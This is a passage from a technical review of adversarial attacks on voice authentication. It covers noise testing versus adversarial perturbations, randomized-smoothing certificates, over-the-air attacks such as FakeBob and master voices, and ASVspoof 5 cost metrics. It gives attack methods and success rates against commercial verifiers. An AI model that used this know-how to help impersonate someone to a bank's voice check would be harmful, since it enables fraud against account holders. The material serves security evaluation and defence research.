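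They then tested this on real image networks. An attack changed the answer of ResNet50, a widely used network, on 94.2% of the images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times larger than the successful attack. Only 2.5% of the images had even one random perturbation that changed the answer. These images had about 150,000 dimensions. For images with 3,072 dimensions, the figure rose to about 41%, so a random search finds many of the faults when there are fewer directions to search. The number of dimensions in three seconds of audio is between these two.

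### What an error rate in noise reveals

So far this looks bad for noise tests. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to argue that they are informative. For a linear model with an error rate of μ in white noise, the distance to the nearest error is

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is the step that turned 1% into 2.33σ above. If the error rate determines the distance, then a tester who measures the rate has also measured how vulnerable the system is.

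The formula was tested on image networks by finding, for each image, the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, and then running an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error found was close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

One result applies to any verifier, linear or not. If a verifier accepts 1% of the noisy copies of a stranger's recording, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, implies that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a recording it accepts. In the three-second example, an attacker could add the hiss to the stranger's speech and, at least half the time, would then need only a further change about 49.5 dB below the speech. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that change, but it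 shows that every verifier with a 1% error rate on the noisy copies has such weak points.

Under this inequality, a measurable error rate in noise proves that there are errors nearby, but a very low rate doesn't rule them out. A verifier could reject a million noisy copies and still accept something very close to the clean recording, if the region it wrongly accepts is narrow enough for random noise to miss. Ford and colleagues show a milder case with a photograph of a panda. From the rate at which noise produced one particular wrong label, the linear formula predicted that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack was allowed to produce any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.

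A measured error rate is still much more useful than a pass mark. Suppose the limit is 3% and two products pass, one with 2.9% errors and the other with 0.01%. By the linear formula, the attacker needs about twice the amplitude against the second product, a difference that a certificate recording only "pass" omits. However, it takes an almost 300-fold reduction in errors to double the required amplitude in this example.

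Measuring error in noise can also expose defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published image defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in white noise. But a tester who relied on noise alone would have wrongly dismissed one network trained on handwritten digits, which had become more resistant to small perturbations without doing any better in noise.

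To use the formula on a voice system, testers would have to measure each recording's failure rate separately. Tests like SVeritas usually mix noise into many people's recordings and report one average failure rate. An average of 1% could mean that every recording fails in 1% of noise samples, or that one recording in a hundred always fails and the rest are far from the boundary. Testers could distinguish these cases by adding thousands of noise samples to the same recording, which takes only computing time.

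Two studies disagree on whether training with noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy and no significant reduction in the number of images open to attack. On either result, a vendor who trains on noise to pass a noise test shouldn't count on much protection against attacks.

### Turning noise tolerance into a guarantee

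A low error rate in noise can become proof against small perturbations if the developer changes the system. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, that answers by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. To certify one input, their procedure is:

1. Make a small number of copies, each with fresh white noise, and note the answer that f gives most often.
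2. Make many more noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often f gives that answer.
3. From the count, compute a value p that the true share exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer together with a radius R. Otherwise return no answer.

When there are only two possible answers, such as accept and reject, the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

No perturbation with a norm below R can change g's answer. A certificate here is a proof about one input, not a document that a laboratory issues for a product.

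The proof is based on the worst possible f. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, the one an attacker can change most easily has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. A perturbation of norm ‖δ‖ reduces that classifier's share of winning votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Every other classifier keeps at least this share, so the winning answer keeps more than half the votes for any f as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

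The guarantee covers g, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a recording, and not the original classifier f. f may misclassify a tiny region of inputs close to a recording, and an attacker who finds that region defeats f. Very few of the noisy copies fall in it, so it hardly affects the vote. A laboratory that ran the noise test and then approved the original verifier would have no guarantee. For the guarantee to apply, the product has to take the vote at every login.

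When p = 99%, R is 2.33σ, the same distance as in the worked example. This distance corresponds to an SNR of 49.5 dB, at which an attack on an unsmoothed linear verifier begins to work. For any smoothed verifier, the proof covers only perturbations quieter than this.

### Why the certified perturbations are so small

Even if f gives the same answer on every noisy copy, a finite number of copies can only support a p slightly below 1. About 100,000 unanimous votes are enough for a radius of roughly 4σ. In the three-second example with 10 dB noise, that radius covers perturbations down to an SNR of about 45 dB. To cover perturbations down to 30 dB with the same number of votes, the smoothing noise would have to be at about −5 dB, which is three times the power of the speech, and the verifier would have to be right almost every time despite that noise. In Baali and colleagues' tests, the EER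 of ECAPA-TDNN was already 19% in hiss at 5 dB.

A similar trade-off exists for images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. The heavier noise needed for the larger radius also reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute, while an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies.

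An attacker can also try to make the vote so close that g returns no answer. If the bank treats this as a refusal, the attack is a nuisance but does not give the attacker access.

### Certificates for speaker recognition

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues applied the method to voice biometrics in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (AAAI 2025). They used two models, ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote, and recordings from VoxCeleb 1 and 2, which are large public collections of speech. Their default set-up had 1,118 enrolled speakers with five recordings each, and test recordings from 118 people. The recordings were three seconds long and sampled at 16 kHz, as in the worked example.

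They average the embeddings of up to 100,000 noisy copies instead of counting votes, and compare the average with the two nearest enrolled speakers. The radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(φ), where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the average moves towards the nearest speaker and away from the second nearest.

| | ECAPA-TDNN | Pyannote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without smoothing | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| EER without smoothing | 0.34% | 1.17% |
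| EER with smoothing | 0.89% | 1.40% |
| Time per certificate | about 120 seconds | about 30 seconds |

Certified accuracy is the share of test recordings that the smoothed model matches to the right speaker with a radius above a given size. Korzh and colleagues report it as curves, which cover radii up to only about 0.004 to 0.006 at their default noise level of σ = 0.01.

Converting a radius to an SNR depends on the level of the speech. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, its norm is about 21.9. A radius of 0.004 corresponds to an SNR of about 75 dB, and 0.006 to about 71 dB. The perturbations in Sankala and colleagues' attack were more than a hundred times larger in amplitude.

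Using more noisy copies would not increase the radius much, because of how the method computes φ. Even if the averaged embedding matched the right speaker's reference perfectly and the nearest other speaker were at right angles to it, φ would be 0.85 and the radius only 1.05σ. With more than a thousand people enrolled, somebody will usually be closer than that, which makes the radius smaller. Korzh and colleagues note that ordinary smoothing over the model's class probabilities gave larger radii, but it needs a model that outputs such probabilities.

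In attack tests, both the plain and the smoothed model withstood much larger perturbations than the certificates cover. The certificates may be very cautious, or the attacks may have been too weak. The paper warns that stronger attacks exist.

The method certifies speaker identification, which determines which enrolled person is speaking, but it doesn't apply directly to speaker verification. Cohen and colleagues' original method could in principle certify a verifier, because a verifier with a fixed reference and threshold is a classifier with two answers. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had already tried smoothing as a practical defence for speaker recognition, and found that the underlying model must first be robust to white noise.

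Other audio certificates are similarly small. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) convert each certified radius R to an SNR by dividing the norm of the recording by R. Their median certificates covered perturbations down to an SNR of 66–84 dB for spoken keywords and 73–91 dB for environmental sounds, depending on σ. The certificates are small partly because the smoothing noise was quiet, with an SNR of about 34 dB at its loudest. The median radius was 3.2σ at every setting, the most that their 10,000 noisy copies could support, so the number of copies, not the model, limited the radius for at least half the recordings.

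Park and colleagues also show that the same radius can correspond to different decibel levels. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both keywords and longer environmental recordings, but this corresponded to 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental recordings. If the system clips loud samples after adding the noise, the certificate covers the clipping and the model together rather than the model alone. Clipping reduced certified accuracy on keywords from 92% to 80%. A laboratory would therefore need to state where the system adds the noise, how it adjusts the volume, and what happens to the audio afterwards.

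Adding the noise to a model's internal representation instead of the waveform may narrow the gap between the perturbations that certificates cover and those that attacks use. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) does this for spoken dialogue systems, not voice authentication. Its certificate covers perturbations up to about −26 dB, but its attacks range from −20 to 0 dB, so even the weakest attack has about twice the amplitude that the certificate covers.

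### Where the argument stops applying

The factor of 219 assumes white noise, and real noise is usually more concentrated. If all the noise fell evenly within a tenth of the directions, and the score depended only on those directions, the factor would fall from 219 to 69. The attack in the worked example would then have to be louder, with an SNR of 39.5 dB instead of 49.5 dB. Telephone audio at 8,000 samples per second has half as many dimensions, which reduces the attacker's advantage over random noise by 3 dB. In both cases, the remaining advantage is still large.

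The SVeritas results are consistent with this. ECAPA-TDNN did worse in crosstalk than in hiss at the same SNR, presumably because the energy of other voices falls where a speaker model is sensitive. The smoothing guarantee requires noise with a known mathematical form, so a tester can't get a certificate by substituting recorded street noise.

Loud noise can also shift a verifier's average score, as well as spreading scores out. If noise makes all recordings score as less like the enrolled customer, a stranger's recording falls further below the acceptance threshold, and the attacker needs a larger perturbation to reach it. The worked example uses a linear score, whose average doesn't shift this way, so it may underestimate the size of the attack needed in very loud noise.

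*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that suits ordinary noise better. It bounds the probability that a countermeasure misclassifies a recording when background noise is drawn at random from a collection, at SNRs between 15 and 30 dB. Even with an allowed error probability of 5%, only 43–46% of the recordings qualified for the guarantee. Some of the rest may have failed because there were too few samples rather than because the countermeasure was weak, and the two cases are hard to distinguish with this method. The bound is also an average over random noise, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the noise.

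Certificates that bound the norm of a change do not cover most spoofing attacks. Turning a recording up by 10% adds a copy of the speech at a tenth of its amplitude, which counts as a perturbation at 20 dB, although a listener would barely notice. Reversing the sign of every sample sounds the same to most people but counts as −6 dB. Both changes are far outside the certificates above, as are ordinary filters and room echo. A cloned sentence differs from any recording of the customer by a signal about as large as the speech itself, so a certificate around a genuine recording does not cover the clone.

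Kushnir and colleagues' method can handle voice cloning and speech synthesis because it needs only random samples of a tool's output. For F5, an open-source speech synthesiser, they could guarantee only that the countermeasure would miss no more than 40% of the fakes. Training the countermeasure on some of F5's output lowered the bound to 23%. Each bound holds only for one tool and one way of choosing the sentences.

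## Experiments with adversarial audio under noise and playback

An adversarial perturbation that works when submitted as an audio file may fail when played through a loudspeaker, because the loudspeaker, the room and background noise alter the sound before it reaches the microphone. Early attacks often failed for this reason. Researchers then accounted for these changes when computing the perturbation, which restored much of its effect.

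### What playback does to a perturbation

*AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists three things that damage an adversarial perturbation during playback: the equipment, the background noise and the room's echoes. Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others, so a perturbation that relies on a weakly reproduced frequency loses much of its effect. Background noise raises or lowers the score at random, but usually only slightly, because little of it lies in the directions that affect the score. It therefore matters most to a perturbation that only just crosses the threshold.

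Echoes can spoil the attacker's aim. Suppose again that the verifier's score is a weighted sum w·x. A room adds delayed, quieter copies of every sound, which is a linear operation and can be written as a matrix R. After playback, the perturbation δ changes the score by

w · (Rδ) = (Rᵀw) · δ

The best direction for the perturbation is now Rᵀw instead of w, and every room has a different R. For example, if part of a 1,000 Hz tone takes a path 17 cm longer than the direct one, it arrives half a cycle late and cancels some of the direct sound. Real verifiers usually measure the energy in each frequency band, so a simple delay affects them less, but echoes also change the balance between bands.

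Verifiers can usually still recognize a speaker after noise and playback, since developers train them on recordings from many rooms and microphones. An adversarial perturbation computed for a clean file is more likely to stop working because it wasn't optimized for those conditions.

### Optimising for many conditions

For a clean file, the attacker looks for a small δ that makes the score s(x + δ) as high as possible. For playback, the attacker maximises the average score over many conditions:

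maximise E_c [ s(T_c(x + δ)) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here c is a condition, such as a particular loudspeaker, room and noise level, and T_c is what that condition does to the audio. E_c is the average over the conditions the attacker expects, and ε limits the size of the perturbation. In the linear case, this average favours the parts of the perturbation that raise the score in most rooms and drops those that raise it in one room and lower it in another.

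If a regulator publishes test levels of 20, 10 and 0 dB, the attacker can include exactly those levels in the average. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the levels secret would help little.

The attack targeted ECAPA-TDNN, one of the models in SVeritas, using 1,000 recordings from ten enrolled speakers. The attackers had full knowledge of the model, and playback was simulated on a computer. An attack succeeded if the model identified the speaker as any of the other nine people, which is much easier than passing as a chosen customer. The table gives the success rates in white noise for the smallest perturbation limit tested.

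| SNR of the attack audio in white noise | Noise not simulated by the attacker | Noise simulated by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 69.7% | 100% |
| 15 dB | 31.0% | 100% |
| 10 dB | 7.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 dB | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| 0 dB | 1.3% | 89.6% |

The attacker had prepared the audio only for white noise, over a range that covered the five test levels. The audio still caused errors at least 97.9% of the time at 0 dB in music, background voices and a mixture of everyday sounds. An attacker who prepares for a broad range of noise levels doesn't need to know which levels or recordings the laboratory will use.

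In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) found a similar recovery with a different attack. They searched for "master voices", single recordings that match as many strangers as possible, so the attacker needs no sample of any victim's speech. In effect, they tried to create artificial versions of the "wolves" that occur naturally among speakers. They set each verifier's threshold for a FAR of 1% and counted how many women the master voice matched in a group not used to optimise it.

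| Model | Optimised for a clean file, tested as a file | Optimised for a clean file, tested after playback | Optimised for playback, tested as a file | Optimised for playback, tested after playback | Ordinary voice after playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | 35.7% | 4.8% | 26.8% | 33.0% | 2.8% |
| Thin ResNet | 68.6% | 7.1% | 43.3% | 51.9% | 2.4% |
| VGGVox | 89.6% | 9.3% | 36.1% | 39.2% | 3.8% |

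Playback removed nearly all the effect unless the attacker had optimised the master voice for it. But on VGGVox, the master voice optimised for playback matched less than half as many women when tested as a clean file as the one optimised for clean files. The playback was again simulated, with random combinations of four loudspeakers, nine rooms and seven microphones, and Marras and colleagues say the attack still needs a real test over the air.

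### Perturbation SNR and room SNR

Papers on these attacks report two different signal-to-noise ratios, sometimes side by side, and it is easy to confuse them.

| | What it compares | What a lower figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation SNR | The speech and the sound the attacker adds to it | A louder perturbation, which usually works better but is easier to hear |
| Room SNR | The attack audio and the background noise at the microphone | A noisier place, where the attack usually works less well |

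An attack "at 10 dB" could be a loud perturbation in a quiet room or a faint one in a noisy room. Chen and colleagues' table gives room SNRs, while the 30.3 dB in Sankala and colleagues' attack is a perturbation SNR.

The room SNR minus the perturbation SNR gives the perturbation's approximate level relative to the noise. For example, with a room SNR of 20 dB and a perturbation SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation is about 10 dB below the noise. A rule that requires tests at 20, 10 and 0 dB sets the room SNR but not the perturbation SNR.

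### Attacks through real loudspeakers

*Who is Real Bob?* (2019) introduced FakeBob, one of the two attacks in SVeritas. The attacker needs no recording of the victim. They submit many slightly different versions of a stranger's recording and use the returned scores to estimate which changes bring it closer to matching the victim's voice.

When submitted as audio files, 99% of the attacks passed an open-source verifier based on i-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding. The attacks averaged a perturbation SNR of 31.6 dB and took 4,200 submissions on average. Tightening the threshold to the EER left the success rate at 99% but raised the number of submissions to about 6,000. All 100 attacks on Talentedsoft, a commercial system from the company behind a Chinese Ministry of Public Security voiceprint standard, also succeeded, after 2,500 submissions on average. In an ordinary test, that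 system's FAR and FRR were both 0.15%.

For playback, the team made the perturbations louder and did not simulate rooms. Against the i-vector verifier, they raised the perturbation amplitude to about twelve times its earlier level, which lowered the SNR to 9.8 dB. They played the audio from a portable speaker to an iPhone one metre away, in a fairly quiet room ten metres long. The verifier accepted 76% of the attacks and made no errors on ordinary recordings played the same way. An older type of verifier accepted every attack, but it also rejected 62% of genuine recordings, so it was barely usable even without attacks.

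In a version of the test where the system had to pick the speaker from five enrolled people or reject the voice, the attack's success rate fell sharply with distance, from 100% at up to one metre to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Across six combinations of loudspeaker and phone, the success rate ranged from 75% to 100%.

FakeBob plays a complete recording, so a system that asks for random digits or detects loudspeakers could stop it. *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that gets past both checks. The attacker reads the requested words aloud while a laptop nearby plays the perturbation. The perturbation is "universal" because it works whatever the attacker says, although it is made for one attacker and one target. Zhang and colleagues first made it fool the speaker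 model, then reduced its effect on speech recognition so that the system would still recognise the right words. They had full knowledge of the speaker model but not of the replay detector or the speech recogniser.

The team tested the attack with three volunteers in a meeting room of about 7.6 by 8.8 metres, with the microphone 1.7 metres from the attacker. Attackers read 15 sentences that the team had not used in the computation. The speaker check accepted every attack between the two male volunteers, compared with 80% when the team used only the first step. The speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 11.4% to 15.0%.

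The 100% success rate applies only to the speaker check. The replay detector passed 67.7% of the physical recordings, so the success rate against the whole system was probably no more than about two thirds. The experiment also used only two male voices, one room and one laptop, which is a narrow basis for any percentage. Still, the set-up closely resembles the apps that PCAC's standard covers, and one co-author worked at d-Ear, which helped draft that standard.

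Kamel and colleagues describe another attack that included an estimate of the room's echoes. It succeeded 98% of the time in digital simulations but 50% in physical playback, and was still sensitive to the playback hardware and background noise. This gap is a reason to be cautious about AS2T's near-perfect results in simulation.

More recent attacks use a model of playback learned from data. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate how sound changes between the loudspeaker and the recording, then optimised perturbations through it. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points. After real playback, the attacks still succeeded at least 33.5% of the time across several speaker models and various loudspeakers and microphones.

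*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a newer physical test, which targeted speech recognition. Researchers played 100 altered English utterances from three speakers to smartphones in an indoor room. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. This shows that the distortion survives playback, but it doesn't give a success rate for impersonation, because making a recogniser transcribe the wrong words is easier than making a verifier accept a particular stranger. The paper leaves different rooms, distances and background noise for later work.

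### FakeBob against four defences

The FakeBob team also tried four defences borrowed from speech recognition. They tested some twice, first with attacks prepared for the undefended system and then with attacks prepared for the defended one.

- **Smoothing** replaces each audio sample with the median of its neighbours. It stopped nearly all the weaker attacks that had not prepared for it, but by then the system refused at least 35% of genuine users, up from 4.2%. Stronger perturbations got through anyway. When the attacker could query the smoothed system, 90% of attacks succeeded after a moderate increase in effort.
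- **Squeezing** lowers the sampling rate and then restores it. A mild version cut the success of the weaker attacks from 99% to 17% while the FRR rose only to 6%, but it had no effect on the stronger ones. A heavier version made the system easier to attack, possibly because it also made the verifier less accurate.
- **Quantization** rounds the audio to coarser values. The system then treated all the recordings as silence and gave no answer to anyone.
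- **Temporal dependency detection** compares the transcript of part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. It did no better than guessing, because FakeBob leaves the words unchanged.

A tester who ran only the weaker, unprepared attacks would have concluded that mild squeezing worked quite well.

### What holds the attacks back

Most of the high success rates come from attackers who knew the target model or could query it freely. Banks don't publish their models, so a real attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a stand-in and hope that it transfers. Chen and colleagues tested transfer among 14 models, using faint perturbations aimed at a chosen speaker. The largest gain on a different model was 17.8 percentage points, and most gains were below five. Louder perturbations transferred better. The FakeBob team computed 100 of these on its own model. When submitted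 as files, 26 fooled Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service, and 70% of those 26, or about 18, also worked after playback.

Transfer also depends on what the attacker changes. Marras and colleagues first made noise-like master voices, which barely transferred. They then used a voice-cloning tool to alter the voice itself instead of adding noise. One set of female master voices made this way for VGGVox matched 38.5% of women on that model and 13–30% on three others, where ordinary voices matched 4–8%. Attackers can also optimise a filter that reshapes the whole recording, as Malafide and Malacopula do.

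Limiting queries makes attacks like FakeBob much harder. With PCAC's recommended maximum of five failures in a row, 2,500 submissions would lock the account about 500 times. Hiding the score also helps, since FakeBob uses it to choose the next change to the audio. Neither measure affects an attacker who prepares entirely on a stand-in model.

Perturbations strong enough for playback are usually audible. In a listening test with 108 valid questionnaires, listeners reported background noise in 84.8% of responses to such recordings, compared with 10.7% for normal recordings. The noise may not matter when nobody is listening, as with a door panel or an automated phone line.

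Software can also detect the noise. The FakeBob team sent 200 attack files to Azure's fixed-phrase verification service. The service refused 190 as "too noisy" and accepted one of the other ten. *Who is Real Bob?* reports this as a 10% success rate, but the rate would be 0.5% under the FIDO Alliance's rules, which count a refusal as a failed attack. The refused files had an average perturbation SNR of 8.8 dB and the others 11.5 dB, so a quality check meant for bad recordings seems to have worked as a defence. The team suspected that the check would also refuse genuine users in noisy places.

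Random prompts stop an attacker from preparing one complete recording in advance, but Zhang and colleagues' attacker could read the prompt. An attacker might also perturb an old recording of the customer until the speech recogniser transcribes it as the requested words. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribed each as one of 16 chosen phrases. They then checked whether two speaker models still matched each altered recording to the original.

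For "open the door", ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet model both matched all 109 speakers at a false match rate of 0.1%. For a 19-word sentence full of difficult consonants, ECAPA-TDNN matched only 44% and the ResNet model 72%. Long prompts may therefore make this attack harder, while short ones offer little protection. Louder perturbations also reduced matches, and the study doesn't fully separate their effect from that of the words. It compared each altered recording with its own original, which is easier to match than a separate enrolment recording, and it didn't test playback.

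The choice of fixed passphrase also seems to matter. Of the ten that Sankala and colleagues attacked, "Okay Google" was the most resistant and a long sentence about birthday parties was highly vulnerable. They don't yet know why. When the attacker could say the right passphrase in their own voice, the perturbation only had to supply the customer's voice, and the verifier accepted 60.52% of comparisons at an average perturbation SNR of 35 dB.

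Telephone calls are the largest gap in this evidence. A phone codec, the software that compresses speech for transmission, discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and an ordinary narrowband call removes everything above about 4,000 Hz. Either could erase part of a perturbation. The playback experiments described here used loudspeakers and microphones but no phone line, so they don't show how well the attacks would work against a bank's call centre. An attacker could add a codec to the simulated conditions, and *Who is Real Bob?* conjectures that strong perturbations would survive MP3 compression, but neither is an experimental result.

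A cloned voice would be simpler for many attackers, since it requires no knowledge of the verifier and often passes, as Hong and colleagues found. FakeBob and master voices are more useful to an attacker who has no recording of the victim.

### What a noise test would have recorded

The FakeBob paper reports ordinary errors and attack success in the same background noise, so the two can be compared directly. The system tested had to pick the speaker from five enrolled people or reject the voice. All the voices were played at an average of 65 dB, so the room SNR is 65 dB minus the noise level. The perturbation SNR was about 8 dB throughout.

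| Background noise | Room SNR | Genuine users refused | Ordinary impostors accepted | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | – | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| White noise, 45 dB | 20 dB | 5% | 0% | 75% |
| White noise, 50 dB | 15 dB | 12% | 6% | 70% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 5 dB | 30% | 0% | 57% |
| White noise, 65 dB | 0 dB | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| White noise, 75 dB | −10 dB | 97% | 10% | 2% |
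| Bus, 60 dB | 5 dB | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Restaurant, 60 dB | 5 dB | 20% | 0% | 50% |

Ordinary impostors would have produced no false accepts in white noise at 20, 5 or 0 dB. The attack succeeded 75% of the time at 20 dB, 57% at 5 dB and 20% at 0 dB. At 5 dB, most attacks still worked even though the perturbation had only about half the power of the noise.

The 0% rates are weak evidence even about ordinary impostors, because the team's impostor set contained only four people. The small set may also be why the rate jumps between 0%, 6% and 10%.

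This system would have failed PCAC's suggested limits anyway, because it refused 5% of genuine users at 45 dB and 30% at 60 dB. But the vendor would have learned only that the system needed to work better for customers in noise. Noise did weaken the attack, but when it was loud enough to almost stop the attack, the system also refused 97% of genuine users. The FakeBob attack also included no specific preparation for the noise.

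AS2T doesn't report error rates in noise without an attack, but the rate for white noise at 0 dB can be estimated. At that level, the unprepared attack caused errors in only 1.3% of recordings. A perturbation designed to cause errors is unlikely to have prevented many, so noise alone probably caused errors in about 1.3% or fewer. A tester who used only this noise would have recorded a very good result for a model that the prepared attack fooled 89.6% of the time. The same reasoning doesn't work for background voices, where the unprepared attack caused errors in 73.4% of recordings and the noise itself may have caused some of them.

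As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran something close to a fixed-level noise test, replacing the perturbation with random noise of the same peak level. The verifier accepted all of the attackers with the perturbation but none with the random noise. The random noise may have been somewhat quieter overall, because equal peaks don't guarantee equal power, but it disturbed the speech recogniser more than the perturbation did.

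The data don't allow this comparison for Talentedsoft or for Sankala and colleagues' verifier, because neither team measured ordinary errors at several noise levels.

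## Shared benchmarks for cloned speech and adversarial filters

Each of these experiments used its own models, recordings and definition of success, so nobody can rank verifiers or defences by comparing the reported percentages. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same recordings and scoring rules. The best known for voice spoofing is ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that grew out of a 2013 conference session. ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, was the first edition to include adversarial attacks.

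### The design of ASVspoof 5

Earlier editions of ASVspoof took most of their speech from about 100 people in a studio-like chamber. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) uses audiobook recordings that 1,922 volunteers made at home on their own equipment.

| Set | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Spoofed recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
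| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Developers train a system on the training set, adjust it on the development set and report its errors on the evaluation set. No speaker or attack appears in more than one set, so a detector that has only memorised the quirks of eight cloning tools should do badly. However, at least half of the 16 evaluation attacks are related to attacks in the development set. For example, attacks A14 and A28 both use YourTTS, an open-source cloning tool.

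The spoofs are also stronger than in earlier editions, because their makers could practise:

1. One group of speech-synthesis experts built cloning systems, and the organisers used the output to train a stand-in verifier and several stand-in countermeasures.
2. Another group built different cloning systems, tried the clones on the stand-ins and adjusted the systems to get more clones through.
3. That group then cloned the voices of new speakers for the development and evaluation sets.
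4. For seven of the evaluation attacks, the clones also went through an adversarial filter.

The cloners had between about ten seconds and 20 minutes of each target's speech. The ten-second case simulates an attacker who secretly records the victim talking to the voice system. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) expected this to be the worst case because the acoustic conditions match those at enrolment.

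An adversarial filter changes the balance of frequencies throughout a recording, much as an equaliser or a room does. Malafide computes a filter that makes the countermeasure classify cloned speech as live. Malacopula targets the verifier and combines filtering with some distortion. Perturbation SNR is a poor measure of how noticeable either attack is, as it is for ordinary filters.

The organisers then passed genuine and spoofed recordings through 11 kinds of compression, including telephone codecs, MP3 and a neural-network codec, and left some uncompressed. One track of ASVspoof 5 tests countermeasures alone. The other track tests complete systems against audio assumed to be injected into a phone line, so it involves no loudspeaker or room. Unlike the noise tests described earlier, neither track adds background noise at set SNRs.

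### Putting a cost on mistakes

For countermeasures, the challenge replaced the EER as its main measure with a detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = β · (share of genuine speech refused) + (share of spoofs accepted)

β = (cost of a refusal / cost of an accepted spoof) · (1 − π) / π

Here π is the expected share of spoofs among all recordings. The organisers set it at 5% and made accepting a spoof ten times as costly as refusing genuine speech, which gives β = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1, while one that refuses 2% of genuine speech and accepts 10% of spoofs has a cost of 0.138.

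Teams competed on the minimum DCF, which uses the threshold that works best once the correct labels are known. The organisers also calculated the actual DCF, which uses a threshold set in advance from the error costs (−ln 1.9, or about −0.64). The winner among teams that could use outside data had a minimum DCF of 0.075 and an actual DCF of 1. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so it would have accepted every spoof at the preset threshold. Fourteen of the 34 entries in that category had an actual DCF of 1.

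This is less serious than it sounds, because the rules didn't require calibrated scores and rescaling them is easy. But a bank has to choose its threshold before the attacks arrive, and neither the minimum DCF nor the EER tests whether it can do that well. PCAC's procedure is a better test because it sets the threshold once and reuses it.

For complete systems, the main measure is the architecture-agnostic DCF (a-DCF), so called because it works whether the system is one model or several:

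a-DCF = 1.58 · (genuine users refused) + 0.16 · (other people accepted) + 0.84 · (spoofs accepted)

The weights are set for a system in which 94.05% of attempts come from genuine users, 0.95% from ordinary impostors and 5% from spoofs, and in which accepting either kind of impostor counts ten times as much as refusing a user. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose both refuse 2% of genuine users. The first accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofs, which gives it a cost of 0.117. The second accepts 10% of ordinary impostors and 1% of spoofs, which gives it a cost of 0.056. A bank that worried more about customers' relatives than about cloned voices might well prefer the first product, despite its higher cost.

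The expected share of spoofs also affects how a system should merge its two scores. Let v be the verifier's score and c the countermeasure's, both as log-likelihood ratios. A v of 5 means the recording is e⁵, or 148, times as likely if it came from the customer as if it came from another person. If both kinds of false accept cost the same, the best combined score, as Kurnaz and colleagues set out, is

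s = −ln[(1 − ρ) · e^(−v) + ρ · e^(−c)]

where ρ is the share of spoofs among all impostor attempts, or 0.84 with the challenge's figures. Take a clone that matches the customer's voice very well (v = 5) but sounds somewhat fake (c = −2). The formula gives −1.8, whereas a plain average gives +1.5. The lower score dominates, so a good voice match can't make up for signs of spoofing. If ρ is zero, the formula ignores the countermeasure altogether. A laboratory that compares complete systems therefore has to state how common it assumes attacks to be.

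### The 2024 results

*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) reports that AASIST, a neural network that many researchers use as a countermeasure, had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019. On ASVspoof 5, its EER was 29.12%, even after training on the new data. Home recordings and stronger attacks probably both contributed to the increase.

The best equal error rate (EER) was 8.61% for teams limited to the official training data and 2.59% for teams that could also use outside data and large pretrained speech models. The leading entries combined several detectors.

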